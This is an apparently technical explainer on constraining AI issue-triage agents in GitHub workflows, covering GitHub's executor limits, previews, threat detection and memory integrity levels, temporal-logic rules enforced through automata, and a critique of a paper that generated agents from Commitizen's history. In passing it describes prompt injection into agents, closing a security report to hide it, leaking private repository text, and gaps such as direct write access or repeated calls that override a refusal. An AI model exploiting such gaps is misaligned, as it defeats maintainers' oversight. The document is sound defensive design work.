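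This doesn't affect the labels, because the executor counts each type of operation separately. It won't apply "wontfix", but whether it applies "bug" may depend on how the agent asked. If the agent made two requests, the executor can reject one and carry out the other. If the agent put both labels in one request, the general rule in GitHub's draft is to reject the whole request if any part breaks a limit, so the executor wouldn't apply "bug" either. The draft's entry on adding labels doesn't mention lists that mix allowed and forbidden labels, so the maintainers would do well to test one before relying on either result.

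At best, issue 412 ends up with the right label but no comment, so the reporter gets no explanation and nobody has asked for the version number. An agent that requested one comment would have achieved more than this one did by requesting three. But if injected text made the agent request fifty comments, none would appear.

When Claude Code refuses an action, the model receives the refusal and may try something else. Here the executor counts the comments after the agent has exited, when GitHub's sample code has already returned a success message to the model for each request. This keeps the agent from looking for a way around the refusal, but also from fixing a harmless mistake. Stating the limit in the model's instructions would probably prevent most of these failures.

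### Choosing the permitted operations

Each operation has its own limit, so maintainers have to consider their combined effect. Closing an issue requires a closing comment, which doesn't count towards the limit on ordinary comments. An agent limited to two comments and one closure can therefore post three comments in a run.

The operation for updating an issue could undo several other limits. It can change the title, description, labels, assignees and milestone, and it can close the issue. GitHub requires the executor to check that the labels exist in the repository, but "wontfix" would pass that check because it exists there. If the calendar maintainers permit this operation so that the agent can tidy up titles, they may also let it close issues and choose labels outside the seven.

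A request to close issue 398, the report of a security flaw that the stranger wanted closed, would satisfy every condition in the specification's entry on closing, including the maximum of one. The executor closes the issue that started the run by default, but the agent may give a different issue's number. The entry only requires that issue to exist in the right repository, and it lists no setting that confines the agent to the issue it is handling. The maintainers should check how their installed version handles this. If they can't confine closures to the current issue, they can leave the operation out and let the agent suggest duplicates in a comment.

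Actions in other repositories also need a setting, which lists the repositories where the maintainers allow them. The draft is inconsistent about what an empty list means. One passage requires the executor to refuse actions in any unlisted repository, while another treats an empty list as no restriction. Maintainers can avoid this ambiguity by filling in the list.

The same draft sets stricter limits on merging. Maintainers can permit an agent to merge pull requests, but the executor must refuse to merge into the repository's default branch, which normally holds the main code. If the agent fixes the fault in 412, a person therefore has to merge the fix or set up another way to merge it.

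### Previews, threat detection and reviewers

Maintainers can try a workflow in staged mode before they let it act. The agent runs as usual, but the executor only produces a preview. The preview shows the total number of actions and the full text, labels and other details of each request. GitHub forbids any write to its platform in this mode.

Staged mode can apply to the whole workflow or to one operation. The calendar maintainers could let the agent add labels immediately and keep closures in preview for a month. The proposal to close 412 as a duplicate of 377 would then appear in a preview, and 412 would stay open. The maintainers would have to close the real duplicates themselves, since a preview doesn't queue actions for approval.

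A threat detection job also examines the agent's requests before the executor applies them. GitHub describes this detection as agentic, so a language model does at least part of it. The model may catch harmful requests that ordinary code can't recognise, such as closing an issue to hide a security report. But it can also miss them, and the requests it examines may contain text that a stranger influenced. Threat detection is an additional safeguard, so maintainers shouldn't loosen the counts and lists because of it.

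According to Rojas, the released version lets a workflow's author require a person to review a run before any job that writes, but it doesn't require this by default. GitHub Next's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that writes need "explicit approval through safe outputs", which means that the author has permitted a type of operation in the header, not that a person has reviewed the particular comment or closure. GitHub designed the system partly to avoid such reviews, arguing that manual approval creates bottlenecks and defeats the purpose of automation. That argument is reasonable for labels but weaker for closing issues, where a mistake can go unnoticed.

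### Memory and the four integrity levels

Agents can keep files from one run to the next. The calendar agent might keep a list of common faults and the issues that first reported them, so that it wouldn't have to search again each time. But a false statement from a stranger's issue could get into the list and influence later runs, including runs of other workflows that never read strangers' text.

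GitHub assigns each run one of four integrity levels, which from most to least trusted are merged, approved, unapproved and none. The level depends on the workflow's guard policy, which sets the trusted and blocked users, trusted bots, repositories and minimum integrity level. Runs at each level store their files on a separate branch. A run can read files only from its own level and more trusted ones.

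Suppose the triage agent accepts issues from anyone and runs at the level "none", while a second workflow writes release notes at the level "merged". The triage agent can read what the second workflow has stored. The second workflow never receives the triage agent's list, so a false entry in that list can't reach the release notes this way. If the maintainers change the guard policy, later runs start without the old files, because data collected under one policy may not be acceptable under another.

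Triage runs all have the level "none" and share the same list, so the levels don't protect them from each other. One false entry could lead the agent to misjudge duplicates until somebody removes it. Maintainers of a small project may find it simpler to give the triage agent no memory and accept some repeated searches.

### A wrong action within the limits

GitHub acknowledges that an agent may still produce "legitimate-seeming but contextually inappropriate content" without exceeding any limit. The mistaken closure of issue 412 is an example. The agent's request to close it has the right fields, refers to a real issue in the right repository and is the only closure in the run. The executor cleans the explanation, posts it and closes the issue. No step compares the faults in 412 and 377 or checks that 377 is still open.

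GitHub recommends monitoring, automatic detection of unusual activity and periodic review for this risk, but all of these may find the mistake only after the agent has made it. The mistake is easy to trace because, by default, each comment ends with a note that names the workflow and links to the run that produced it. GitHub also logs the agent's network connections, model calls and tool use, so a maintainer who doubts the closure can find out what the agent read before requesting it. The logs don't show that a person approved the agent's actions.

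For a small project, a weekly review of the issues the agent has closed might be enough. It would take a few minutes, and a maintainer who knows the code would probably notice that issue 412 described a new fault. A busy project would need to check a sample or stop the agent from closing issues.

### Reading, direct write access and custom jobs

An agent can still leak what it has read, because limits on writing don't limit reading. According to GitHub, a workflow can read other repositories if the maintainers give it a personal access token that covers them. The write limits would still allow a public comment containing private text from one of those repositories.

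GitHub Actions hides registered passwords and keys, and a scanner searches for text that resembles a credential. GitHub rates the scanner's effectiveness as only medium because it can miss credentials in new formats. Rojas reports that the released version adds enclaves, which are isolated environments intended to prevent leaks when a workflow uses several repositories.

Maintainers can also bypass the executor. GitHub Next says a workflow's author can give the agent general write permissions, but advises against it. An agent with write access to issues could send its own requests to GitHub, and those requests wouldn't be subject to the limits on labels and comments. P and W would then overlap, which the specification forbids.

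InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) warns that the protections don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs, so they depend on how each workflow is set up. Custom jobs are parts of a workflow that maintainers write themselves. If a custom job posts the agent's text to GitHub with its own credential, the text is unchecked unless the job's author wrote the checks.

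Some projects run an agent's command-line program inside a job with broad write access. Mynavi News' *GitHub Agentic Workflowsを発表* (2026), a Japanese report on the technical preview, considers GitHub's approach easier to control and audit than this. Both approaches can use the same agent, and they differ mainly in which job holds the write credential. Maintainers can find out which approach their own workflow takes by checking the agent job's permissions in the compiled file. If any permission ends in "write", the agent can change the repository without going through the executor.

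## How does a rule about a process become a check on an agent's next action?

GitHub's executor applies the same limits to a request regardless of what has already happened to the issue. But many of a project's rules are about the order of events. The calendar maintainers may want the agent to search for earlier reports before it closes an issue, or to explain each closure to the reporter afterwards. To check rules like these, a program needs a record of past events and an exact definition of each rule. Researchers who study business processes, such as ticket booking and university admissions, had developed both before anyone built issue agents.

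### Event logs and traces

An event log is a time-ordered record of who did what. *Process discovery on deviant traces and other stranger things* (2021) describes a standard format in which each event belongs to one case and has an activity name and a timestamp. Here, each case is one issue, and a trace is the sequence of events for that case.

Issue 405 in the calendar repository repeats an older report, and a maintainer agreed to close it. Its trace has six events:

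| Time | Who | Activity | Detail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday 09:00 | Reporter | open | Reports that birthdays appear twice |
| Monday 09:01 | Agent | search | Finds issue 310, about the same fault |
| Monday 09:01 | Agent | label | Adds "bug" |
| Monday 09:02 | Agent | comment | Asks which version the reporter uses |
| Monday 18:30 | Maintainer | approve | Accepts the proposed closure |
| Monday 18:31 | Agent | close | Closes 405 as a duplicate of 310 |

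For questions of order, only the activities matter, so the trace is ⟨open, search, label, comment, approve, close⟩.

The opening, the label, the comment and the closure all appear on the issue's page on GitHub. The search doesn't, so the program that runs the agent has to log it. The approval is also an event, so a rule can refer to it just as it can to a search. But the program must record an approval only when a maintainer gives one. If the agent could add that event to the log itself, it could bypass any rule that requires approval.

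The maintainers also have to decide what counts as one case. If each issue has its own trace, a search made for issue 405 doesn't count for issue 412, whereas if the whole repository shares a trace, one search counts for every later closure. They also have to define activity names carefully. Here "comment" means a comment by the agent, so the reporter's replies don't count toward a limit on comments.

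### Flowcharts and constraints

A maintainer could turn the trace of issue 405 into a flowchart: open, search, label, comment, get approval, close. An agent that followed it would be a pipeline. The flowchart allows only steps that have an arrow, so it doesn't cover a maintainer adding the label before the agent has searched, or an issue that needs no comment. The maintainers could add more arrows, but they would have to foresee every acceptable order.

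A process constraint forbids or requires certain events and allows everything else. *Declarative Process Specifications* (Di Ciccio and Montali, 2022) therefore calls constraints "open" and flowcharts, which allow only the sequences drawn in them, "closed". Suppose the six events each happen once, starting with the opening. The flowchart allows only one of the 120 possible orders. If the maintainers instead require only that the search and the approval come before the closure, 40 orders are acceptable.

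In *DECLARE*, Pesic, Schonenberg and van der Aalst presented a prototype system that uses constraints of this kind to manage loosely structured work. The system's language is also called DECLARE. In a later paper, they argued that the approach gives a better balance between flexibility and support for the people doing the work. They had human workers in mind, but an issue agent also chooses its own steps. Constraints let it adapt to each issue while the maintainers fix the few orderings they care about.

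However, an open set of rules allows anything the maintainers forgot to forbid. If they write rules about closing issues but none about assigning them, the agent may assign an issue to anyone at any time. Constraints on order therefore work best when combined with a short list of permitted actions.

### Six templates and their formulas

DECLARE has templates with one or two blanks for activities. "Every closure needs an earlier search" is the precedence template with "search" and "close" filled in. Each template has a fixed meaning in linear temporal logic on finite traces (LTLf), which is ordinary logic with added symbols for time. Because traces are finite, "eventually" means before the end of the trace.

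The formulas use these symbols, where φ and ψ are statements about an event, such as "this is a closure":

- □φ: φ is true at this event and at every later one.
- ◇φ: φ is true at this event or at some later one.
- ◆φ: φ is true at this event or at some earlier one.
- ○φ: there is a next event, and φ is true there.
- ⊖φ: there is a previous event, and φ is true there.
- φ S ψ, read "φ since ψ": ψ is true at this event or an earlier one, and φ is true at every event after that one, up to and including this event.

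The sign ¬ means "not", and → means "if … then". A trace satisfies a rule if the rule's formula is true at the trace's first event.

| Template | Meaning | Formula | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existence(x) | x happens at least once | ◇x | Every issue gets a label |
| Absence(x) | x never happens | □¬x | The agent never assigns anyone |
| Response(x, y) | After every x, y happens at some point | □(x → ◇y) | A comment follows every closure |
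| Precedence(x, y) | y happens only if x has happened before | □(y → ◆x) | A search comes before any closure |
| Alternate precedence(x, y) | Before every y there is an x, with no other y in between | □(y → ⊖(¬y S x)) | Every closure has its own approval |
| Not-coexistence(x, y) | x and y never happen in the same trace | ◇x → ¬◇y | The agent never both closes an issue as a duplicate and opens a pull request for it |

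Absence also has a numbered form, "Absence 2", which allows x to happen at most once. Its formula is □(x → ¬○◇x), which means that after x happens, it never happens again.

A rule's everyday wording can make it unclear what its template allows. *Explain, Adapt and Retrain* (2023) uses short traces to illustrate the response template, which requires a later b for every a. The trace ⟨a, a, b, c⟩ satisfies the rule because the single b comes after both a's. The trace ⟨a, b, a, c⟩ breaks it because no b follows the second a. In the calendar repository, an agent could therefore close an issue, close it again after somebody reopened it, and satisfy "a comment follows every closure" with one comment after the second closure.

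### From a formula to an automaton

A program must decide whether to allow an action before the trace ends, so it first turns each formula into a finite automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them as events arrive. Standard algorithms build this automaton so that it accepts exactly the finite traces that satisfy the formula.

The automaton for "a search comes before any closure" has three states. It starts in a waiting state. From there, a search moves it to a safe state, and a closure moves it to a broken state. Once it enters the safe or broken state, it stays there. Any other event, such as a label, changes nothing. The waiting and safe states are accepting, because a trace that ended in either one would satisfy the rule.

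"Accepting" and "not accepting" are too coarse for an unfinished trace. An issue with no search and no closure satisfies the rule, but a hasty closure could still break it. Monitoring systems therefore use four verdicts. Let t be the trace so far and t·u the same trace after some further events u:

- Satisfied for good: t satisfies the rule, and so does t·u for every possible u.
- Satisfied for now: t satisfies the rule, but some t·u does not.
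- Violated for now: t does not satisfy the rule, but some t·u does.
- Violated for good: t does not satisfy the rule, and neither does any t·u.

A sequence of events can continue in infinitely many ways, but the automaton has only a few states, so a program can work out the verdict for each state in advance. It marks an accepting state "satisfied for good" if every state reachable from it is also accepting, and "satisfied for now" otherwise. It marks a non-accepting state "violated for good" if no accepting state is reachable from it, and "violated for now" otherwise. Monitoring then takes one lookup per event. Earlier systems used such "coloured" automata, and De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020) proved in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* that the method always gives the right verdict.

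A monitor reports a violation after it has happened. To prevent one, the program has to try the event out before carrying it out:

1. The agent requests an action, such as closing issue 405.
2. The program translates the request into an activity, here "close", in the trace of issue 405.
3. It works out which state the automaton would reach if this event happened next.
4. If the verdict there is "violated for good", it refuses the action and leaves the trace as it was.
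5. Otherwise it carries out the action, adds the event to the trace and moves the automaton to the new state.

*AgentLTL* (2026) applies this method to language model agents. Its program appends the proposed tool call to the trace, tests every constraint it can enforce, and allows the call if it violates none of them. Each constraint has a severity that determines what happens after a violation. A "soft block" refuses the call and sends the agent an error so it can correct itself. A "hard stop" would end the run, although the experiments didn't use it.

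A third setting, "block and warn", refuses a call once but executes it if the agent's very next call is identical. *AgentLTL* treats the repetition as a deliberate override. That may be reasonable for advice, such as a preferred order of steps, but it would be a poor way to handle approvals. An agent could repeat a refused call to close an issue because it ignored the warning, and the issue would close without anyone's consent.

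Some rules depend on what a tool returned as well as on the order of calls. For example, the maintainers might let the agent close an issue only if an earlier search found an open issue on the same fault. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) lets rules refer to results, but only those of past steps. A rule can therefore refer to what the search found, but can't require that the closure being checked will succeed. Because of this restriction, the result of an allowed action can't put a run that has followed the rules so far in violation of them. This supports the paper's proof that any run obeys the rules unless it ends in an error.

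Like the executor's other checks, this one is ordinary code, and it can refuse only actions that pass through it. If a maintainer closes an issue on GitHub's website, or another bot closes one, the program can only record the event and update its automata.

### Three rules for issue 405

Suppose the calendar maintainers had three rules in force when the agent handled issue 405. A search must come before any closure (precedence), a comment must follow every closure (response), and the agent may comment at most once per issue (absence 2). The table gives the verdicts after each event.

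| Event | Search before closing | Comment after closing | At most one comment | All three together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| open | Satisfied for now | Satisfied for now | Satisfied for now | Satisfied for now |
| search | Satisfied for good | Satisfied for now | Satisfied for now | Satisfied for now |
| label | Satisfied for good | Satisfied for now | Satisfied for now | Satisfied for now |
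| comment | Satisfied for good | Satisfied for now | Satisfied for now | Satisfied for now |
| approve | Satisfied for good | Satisfied for now | Satisfied for now | Satisfied for now |
| close (proposed) | Satisfied for good | Violated for now | Satisfied for now | Violated for good |

If the agent had tried to close the issue right after it was opened, the precedence rule alone would have stopped it. Once the search has happened, that rule no longer blocks any action.

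The last row is harder to judge because no single rule gives a reason to refuse the closure. A comment would fix the temporary violation of the response rule, but the agent has already used its only comment to ask about the version. If the program checks the rules one at a time, it closes issue 405 and then refuses the explanation, leaving the reporter with a closed issue and an unanswered question. If it checks them together, it refuses the closure, because no continuation could satisfy all three rules.

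To check rules together, the program combines their automata into one, whose states record the current state of each original automaton. It then works out the verdicts for the combined states as before. *Runtime Verification of LTL-Based Declarative Process Models* (Maggi, Westergaard and colleagues, 2011) gives an example from maritime safety. One rule says that if a ship moors, it must travel under engine power at some time, because the harbour doesn't let sailing ships moor. Another says that a ship never travels both under sail and under engine power. If a ship moors and then sets sail, it hasn't permanently broken either rule, but it can no longer satisfy both.

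Maggi and colleagues look for the smallest sets of conflicting rules, where removing any one rule ends the conflict, because a refusal that cites every rule wouldn't help anyone fix the problem. For issue 405, that set contains the response rule and the limit on comments, but not the precedence rule. The maintainers could allow a second comment, or stop counting explanations of closures towards the limit.

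The combined automaton can also reveal conflicting rules before any agent runs. Suppose one rule says that a comment must follow every label, and another says that a label must follow every comment. Both sound sensible to someone who wants to keep labels and discussion in step. But each comment then requires a later label, which requires another comment, so no finite trace containing either can satisfy both rules. Di Ciccio and Montali call an activity "dead" if no acceptable trace contains it, as is the case here for both labelling and commenting. Checking each rule separately would let the agent begin this endless exchange, while the combined check would refuse the first label. Maintainers can find such mistakes by having the program test whether each permitted action appears in at least one acceptable trace.

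Combining automata can take a lot of computation because the number of possible states may multiply with each added rule. In Di Ciccio and Montali's admissions example, four rules with three states each could have produced 81 combinations, but the combined automaton had only 13 states. A small project with a handful of rules is unlikely to have this problem.

### Refusals and duties

Some templates can never justify a refusal on their own. A program can enforce "a search comes before any closure" by refusing to let an agent close an issue before it has searched. It can't enforce "a comment follows every closure" this way, because the agent breaks that rule by failing to comment, and refusing its other requests won't produce the comment.

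The four verdicts reflect this difference. A response rule that is violated for now is satisfied again once the missing event occurs, so on its own it is never permanently violated. The same is true of existence rules.

| Template | Verdict at the start | Can it be violated for good? | What the program can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existence(x) | Violated for now | No | Keep a record that x is still due |
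| Response(x, y) | Satisfied for now | No | After x, keep a record that y is still due |
| Absence(x) | Satisfied for now | Yes, by x | Refuse x |
| Precedence(x, y) | Satisfied for now | Yes, by y without an earlier x | Refuse y until x has happened |
| Alternate precedence(x, y) | Satisfied for now | Yes, by y without a new x | Refuse y until x has happened again |
| Not-coexistence(x, y) | Satisfied for now | Yes, by whichever comes second | Refuse the second one |

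A program that refused every action leading to "violated for now" would be too strict. Under the response rule, it would refuse every closure, because the required comment can only come after the closure. It would be even stricter under the existence rule "every issue gets a label". That rule starts out violated for now, so the program would refuse any first step except adding the label.

The program can also enforce duties at the end of a run. *MENTOR* (2026) checks an agent's tool calls against temporal rules that exclude forbidden behaviour and require the agent to meet its obligations before it finishes. For an issue agent, the program could respond to the model's final answer with a message that issue 405 still needs a comment, much as Copilot's command-line program prompts a model to continue. This should often work, but the model may fail to produce a suitable comment, and the program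 can't repeat the message indefinitely if the run has a spending limit.

Ordinary code can also perform some duties itself. If the agent closes an issue and stops, the code could post a standard explanation with a link to the original report. It can't perform duties that depend on another person. For example, the rule "an answer follows every request for information" depends on the reporter, who may never reply, and code can't make a maintainer approve anything either.

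Maintainers can often avoid the problem by reversing the order. "A comment comes before any closure" is a precedence rule, so the program can block the closure until a comment has been posted. On issue 405, the agent's question about the version would count as that comment, so the maintainers should define a separate "explain" activity and require it instead. GitHub's executor does both steps in a single action, posting the explanation before it closes the issue. If the closure then fails, the reporter has an explanation for a closure that hasn't happened, but a maintainer can easily correct that.

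Duties also need a deadline. In LTLf, a duty is due by the end of the trace, but an issue's trace has no obvious end because anyone with sufficient permission can reopen the issue. For duties the agent can meet, the end of its run is a practical deadline. The basic DECLARE templates don't measure time, so they can't express the Kubernetes practice of closing an issue if 20 days pass without an answer. That requires an extension of DECLARE with time limits, or a timer that adds an event such as "20 days passed" to the trace.

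### One approval and many closures

The constraint precedence(approve, close) does not fully capture the rule "A maintainer must approve before the agent closes an issue." Once someone approves one closure, the constraint is satisfied for the rest of the trace, so the program will not block any later closure.

Suppose a maintainer approves the closure of issue 405 on Monday. On Tuesday the reporter explains that the older fault affected only imported birthdays, and a maintainer reopens the issue. On Wednesday the agent tries to close it again. The table compares plain precedence with alternate precedence.

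| Event | Precedence | Alternate precedence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| approve | Satisfied for good | Satisfied for now, and a closure may follow |
| close | Satisfied for good | Satisfied for now, but another closure needs a new approval |
| reopen | Satisfied for good | Satisfied for now, but another closure needs a new approval |
| close (proposed) | Satisfied for good, so the program allows it | Violated for good, so the program refuses it |

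Alternate precedence requires each closure to follow an approval given since the last closure. Its automaton has three states: no unused approval, unused approval, and violation. An approval moves the automaton to the second state, and a closure then uses up the approval and returns the automaton to the first. A closure without an unused approval would lead to the violation state, so the program blocks it.

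The difference is larger if one trace covers a whole run or a whole repository. Under plain precedence, the approval for issue 405 would let the agent close every other issue too, including 398, the report of a security flaw. Alternate precedence would allow only one closure for each approval, but the agent could still close 398 after the maintainer approved closing 405, because the order of events would be correct.

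To prevent this, the rule has to include the issue number, so that close(405) requires approve(405). Keeping a separate trace for each issue has the same effect. *MENTOR* gives its statements parameters, so that a check of the distance between two cities counts only for bookings on that route. A solver, of the kind Progent uses to compare policies, checks that the arguments of each call match. The maintainers could likewise require the agent to read issue 310 before it closes 405 as a duplicate of 310.

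Alternate precedence also has two effects that maintainers might not expect. If a maintainer approves twice in a row, the agent may still close only one issue, because the second approval leaves the automaton in the same "unused approval" state. Unused approvals also don't expire, so the agent could close the issue a month after Monday's approval, even if the reporter had posted new evidence in the meantime.

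DECLARE has a stricter template, chain precedence, which requires the approval to be the event immediately before the closure. Any new comment in the trace would then cancel the approval. This keeps the agent from acting on an approval given before new evidence arrived, but on a busy issue a stranger could hold up a closure indefinitely by commenting after each approval. None of these templates ties an approval to the exact text and details of the action, which requires more than a rule about order.

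### Finding rules in old traces

Maintainers may not know all the rules they follow. Process mining can suggest some by searching an event log for constraints that past traces satisfied. The usual method tries every combination of templates and activities. With ten activities, each template that relates two different activities gives 90 candidates, because their order matters. A program then measures how well each candidate fits the log and discards those that score below a chosen threshold.

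Counting satisfied traces isn't enough, because a trace can satisfy a rule without testing it. For example, an issue that has never been closed satisfies "a comment comes before any closure". Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. The event that tests a rule is its trigger, or activation. Closure is the trigger for both precedence(comment, close) and response(close, comment).

Di Ciccio and Montali define two measures that leave out vacuous cases:

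support = (traces that contain the trigger and satisfy the rule) / (all traces)

confidence = (traces that contain the trigger and satisfy the rule) / (traces that contain the trigger)

Suppose the calendar repository has a log of ten issues from before the maintainers installed the agent. They closed six once each, after commenting, and a seventh without commenting. The author of the eighth kept reopening it, so they closed it three times, also without commenting. The last two issues are still open.

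Eight of the ten traces satisfy "a comment comes before any closure", but two of those are open issues, which satisfy it only because they have no closure. The rule's support is therefore 6/10 = 0.6. Eight issues contain a closure, and six of these have a comment before it, so the rule's confidence is 6/8 = 0.75.

Suppose that none of the ten issues led to a pull request. The rule "a comment follows every pull request" then holds in all ten traces, and a program that counted satisfied traces would give it a perfect score. Its support is 0, and its confidence is also 0 because the definition uses 1 as the denominator when there are no triggers. The log contains no evidence for or against the rule. The maintainers may still want to adopt it, since many useful prohibitions concern events that have never happened, but they would have to justify it with reasons from outside the log. *Discriminative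 Rule Learning for Outcome-Guided Process Model Discovery* (2025) records this case, called vacuous satisfaction, separately from satisfaction and violation.

A rule can have low support and still be reliable. In Di Ciccio and Montali's invented log of 568 university applications, one rule requires an evaluation before each rejection. Only 262 applications contain a rejection, so the rule's support is 0.461, but every rejection followed an evaluation, so its confidence is 1. Confidence matters more than support for a check on an agent's actions, as long as the trigger has occurred often enough for the confidence figure to be reliable.

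Counting by trace treats an issue closed without a comment once the same as one closed that way three times. A program can instead count each trigger, which here is a closure. The ten issues contain ten closures, six of which came after a comment, so confidence by event is 6/10 = 0.6. Support by event divides those six closures by all the events in the log, including labels and comments, so it is usually small. In the admissions log, a rule that nobody broke has a support by event of only 0.129.

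Support and confidence also have two definitions in the literature, according to *SQL Queries for Declarative Process Mining on Event Logs of Relational Databases* (2015). Under the one in *Comprehensive Process Drift Detection with Visual Analytics* (2019), support is the share of triggers that satisfy the rule, and confidence is that share multiplied by the proportion of traces that contain the trigger. The calendar rule then has a support of 0.6 and a confidence of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If a maintainer sets a minimum confidence of 0.5, whether the rule is kept depends on which definition the tool uses.

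After measuring the candidate rules, the program removes redundant ones. For example, any trace that satisfies alternate precedence also satisfies plain precedence for the same activities. The method Di Ciccio and Montali describe keeps the stricter rule if its scores are at least as good as the looser rule's.

This can produce rules without real evidence in the log. In the calendar log, alternate precedence(comment, close) has the same scores as plain precedence. The two would differ only if somebody had commented, closed the issue, and later closed it again without a new comment, and none of the ten traces contains that sequence. The program would still keep alternate precedence, and an agent bound by it could not close a reopened issue without commenting again. That may be good practice, but nothing in the log shows that the maintainers followed it. In the admissions example, discovery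 also returns stricter rules than some of those in the original specification.

If the maintainers set the confidence threshold at 0.95, as Di Ciccio and Montali do in their example, two issues that break the rule "a comment comes before any closure" are enough to discard it. Those issues might have been closed carelessly, which the rule should prevent, or they might be spam, which can be closed without a comment. The scores are the same in both cases, so a maintainer has to read the issues to find out.

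Some discovery methods learn from good and bad examples separately. *Process discovery on deviant traces and other stranger things* looks for a small set of constraints that distinguishes two groups of traces, such as acceptable and unacceptable ones. For triage, the maintainers would first have to sort their old issues into those they had handled well and those they hadn't. That takes time, but it lets the program learn to avoid mistakes such as wrongly closing an issue. Ordinary discovery would count those mistakes as normal practice because it treats every trace as a good example. The quality of past decisions matters even more when researchers generate whole agents from a project's history, as they did with Commitizen.

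## What happened when issue agents were generated from one project's history?

Bala, Fournier and colleagues (2026), in *Using Process Mining to Generate AI Agents from Software Engineering Process Records*, generated an application with five agents from eight years of records from Commitizen, an open source tool that helps programmers describe their saved code changes in a standard format. Their method, PM4AA, uses process mining to find out who does what in a project, then has language models write agents from the results. The agents produced plausible plans for three test issues. But no test showed a check blocking an action, and people who read the agents' descriptions mostly couldn't tell when an agent had to wait for approval.

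### From the log to eight roles

Software for running teams of coding agents usually comes with fixed roles, such as programmer, reviewer and tester. Bala and colleagues object that projects differ too much for fixed roles. A safety-critical system, for example, may require formal verification that a simple utility doesn't need. They also wanted to avoid both a single agent that does everything, which is hard to build and test, and many small agents that constantly have to coordinate. So they looked for roles in the records of what contributors had done.

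The first step extracts an event log from GitHub with PyStack't, a program designed for this purpose (Bosmans, Peeperkorn and De Smedt, 2025). The log is "object-centric", meaning one event can belong to several things at once, such as an issue, a commit and a user. Commitizen's log runs from November 2017 to November 2025 and contains 21,488 events, 1,459 issues, 2,765 commits and 589 users.

The second step classifies each commit by the kind of task it performed. By convention, Commitizen's commit messages begin with a type, such as "feat" for a new feature, "fix" for a repair or "docs" for documentation. A short program reads the type and assigns the commit to one of ten classes. This worked for 1,721 commits, or 62.2%. That isn't a high share for a project that makes a tool to enforce the convention, and the share would presumably be lower in projects that follow the convention less strictly.

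In the third step, a fixed list of rules gives each user exactly one role. The fourth step splits the log by role, so each piece contains every event in which someone with that role took part. The table shows the result and the agent that each role eventually became.

| Role | How a user gets it | Users | Events | Resulting agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Issue reporter | Has no commits | 425 | 16,037 | Issue reporter |
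| Bot | GitHub marks the account as automated | 6 | 3,394 | Bot workflow |
| Maintainer | At least 20 commits in at least three classes | 8 | 2,149 | Implementation |
| Contributor | Fits no other role | 66 | 236 | Implementation |
| Quality engineer | Mostly quality work, such as tests | 37 | 194 | Quality |
| Feature developer | Mostly new features | 20 | 100 | Implementation |
| Technical writer | Mostly documentation | 23 | 71 | Technical writer |
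| DevOps engineer | Mostly build and release work | 4 | 15 | Implementation |

The event counts add up to 22,196, more than the whole log contains, presumably because an event that involves users in two roles goes into both parts.

Bala and colleagues chose the threshold of 20 commits by judgement and say that other projects should adjust it. They also acknowledge that assigning each person one role is a simplification. The eight maintainers also wrote tests and documentation, but this work counts as maintainer activity, which leaves only 71 events for modelling the technical writer role.

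### Maintainers among the issue reporters

The six roles that commit code have a total of 2,765 events, exactly the number of commits in the log. So according to the log, nobody who committed code to Commitizen also opened an issue, wrote a comment or closed anything in eight years.

That can't be right, because Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / commitizen-tools issue stats* attributes 105 of 336 issues to contributors and 35 to members. These figures cover all the repositories of the organisation behind Commitizen. The person who opened the most issues (31) is also the most active maintainer.

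PyStack't's documentation suggests an explanation. GitHub often can't link a commit to an account, and PyStack't then creates a separate user from the name on the commit. A maintainer may therefore appear in the log twice, once as a name with only commits and once as an account with only issue activity. PM4AA would classify the account as an issue reporter because it has no commits.

This is an inference from the published numbers, but the description of the issue reporter role supports it. The role's typical sequences include reviewing a pull request, merging it and closing it. An ordinary reporter can't merge pull requests on GitHub, so at least some of the 425 "issue reporters" had far more authority than the name implies.

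For an issue agent, this matters more than any error in the commit counts, because the agent modelled on issue reporters learns from a mixture of strangers who filed one bug and maintainers who ran the project. If the log shows that this role closes issues, we can't tell from it which group closed them.

### Three models and a description

The fifth step derives three models from each role's part of the log. The first is a graph of which activities directly follow one another and which objects they involve. It leaves out anything that makes up less than about 2% of the role's events, or about 320 occurrences for issue reporters. The rest defines the scope of the agent's work. The second is a flowchart in BPMN, a standard notation for business processes. The third is a set of DECLARE constraints, which Bala and colleagues intend as guardrails for the agent.

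A role with only one kind of activity can't yield useful constraints, because there is no order to discover. All six committing roles had only one kind of activity, so the constraints were informative only for issue reporters and bots. The four roles that became the implementation agent, which changes code, contributed no behavioural rules.

A small language model then writes a description of each role from its statistics. It described issue reporters as having a communicative role that follows issues from creation to closure. People also read a shorter specification of each agent. In the issue reporter's specification, the agent's tasks include summarising issues, asking for missing facts, detecting duplicates and suggesting labels, and it should avoid changing code directly or closing issues "without strong resolution evidence".

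The advice about evidence is sensible, but it probably came from the language model's general knowledge of software projects rather than from the log. PyStack't's documentation lists only one attribute for events on an issue, the author's relationship to the project. The log therefore records that somebody added a label or a comment, but not which label or what the comment said, so a program can't learn from it what counted as good evidence for closing an issue.

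In the last step, IBM BOB, a coding assistant that combines several language models, used all these files to write the application. BOB built it with LangGraph, a framework in which a program passes shared data between connected steps, some of them run by language models. BOB's instructions were to "facilitate and automate, where possible" the handling of GitHub issues. They didn't mention permissions, refusals or approval.

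BOB merged four of the roles into one implementation agent because their work looked similar. Bala and colleagues defend this as more practical than copying the organisation exactly, and it probably is. But the merger puts maintainers, who decide what enters the code, in the same role as outside contributors, who can only propose changes. The merged role therefore doesn't specify whose permissions the agent should have.

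### "Closed at least once"

Bala and colleagues print one of the constraints they discovered, Existence1[closed], which requires the activity "closed" to occur at least once in each issue's trace.

To be kept, a constraint needed a support of at least 0.5. The mining library they used comes from Donadello, Riva and colleagues (2022), in *Declare4Py*, and it defines support as the share of all traces that satisfy the constraint:

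support = (traces that satisfy the rule) / (all traces)

A threshold of 0.5 therefore keeps a rule even if half the traces break it, which allows up to 729 exceptions across 1,459 issues. That may be acceptable in a summary of what usually happens, but few maintainers would consider something a rule if they followed it only half the time.

This measure, unlike Di Ciccio and Montali's, also counts traces in which a rule never applies. Counting them would raise the support of "a comment comes before any closure" in the calendar repository from 0.6 to 0.8.

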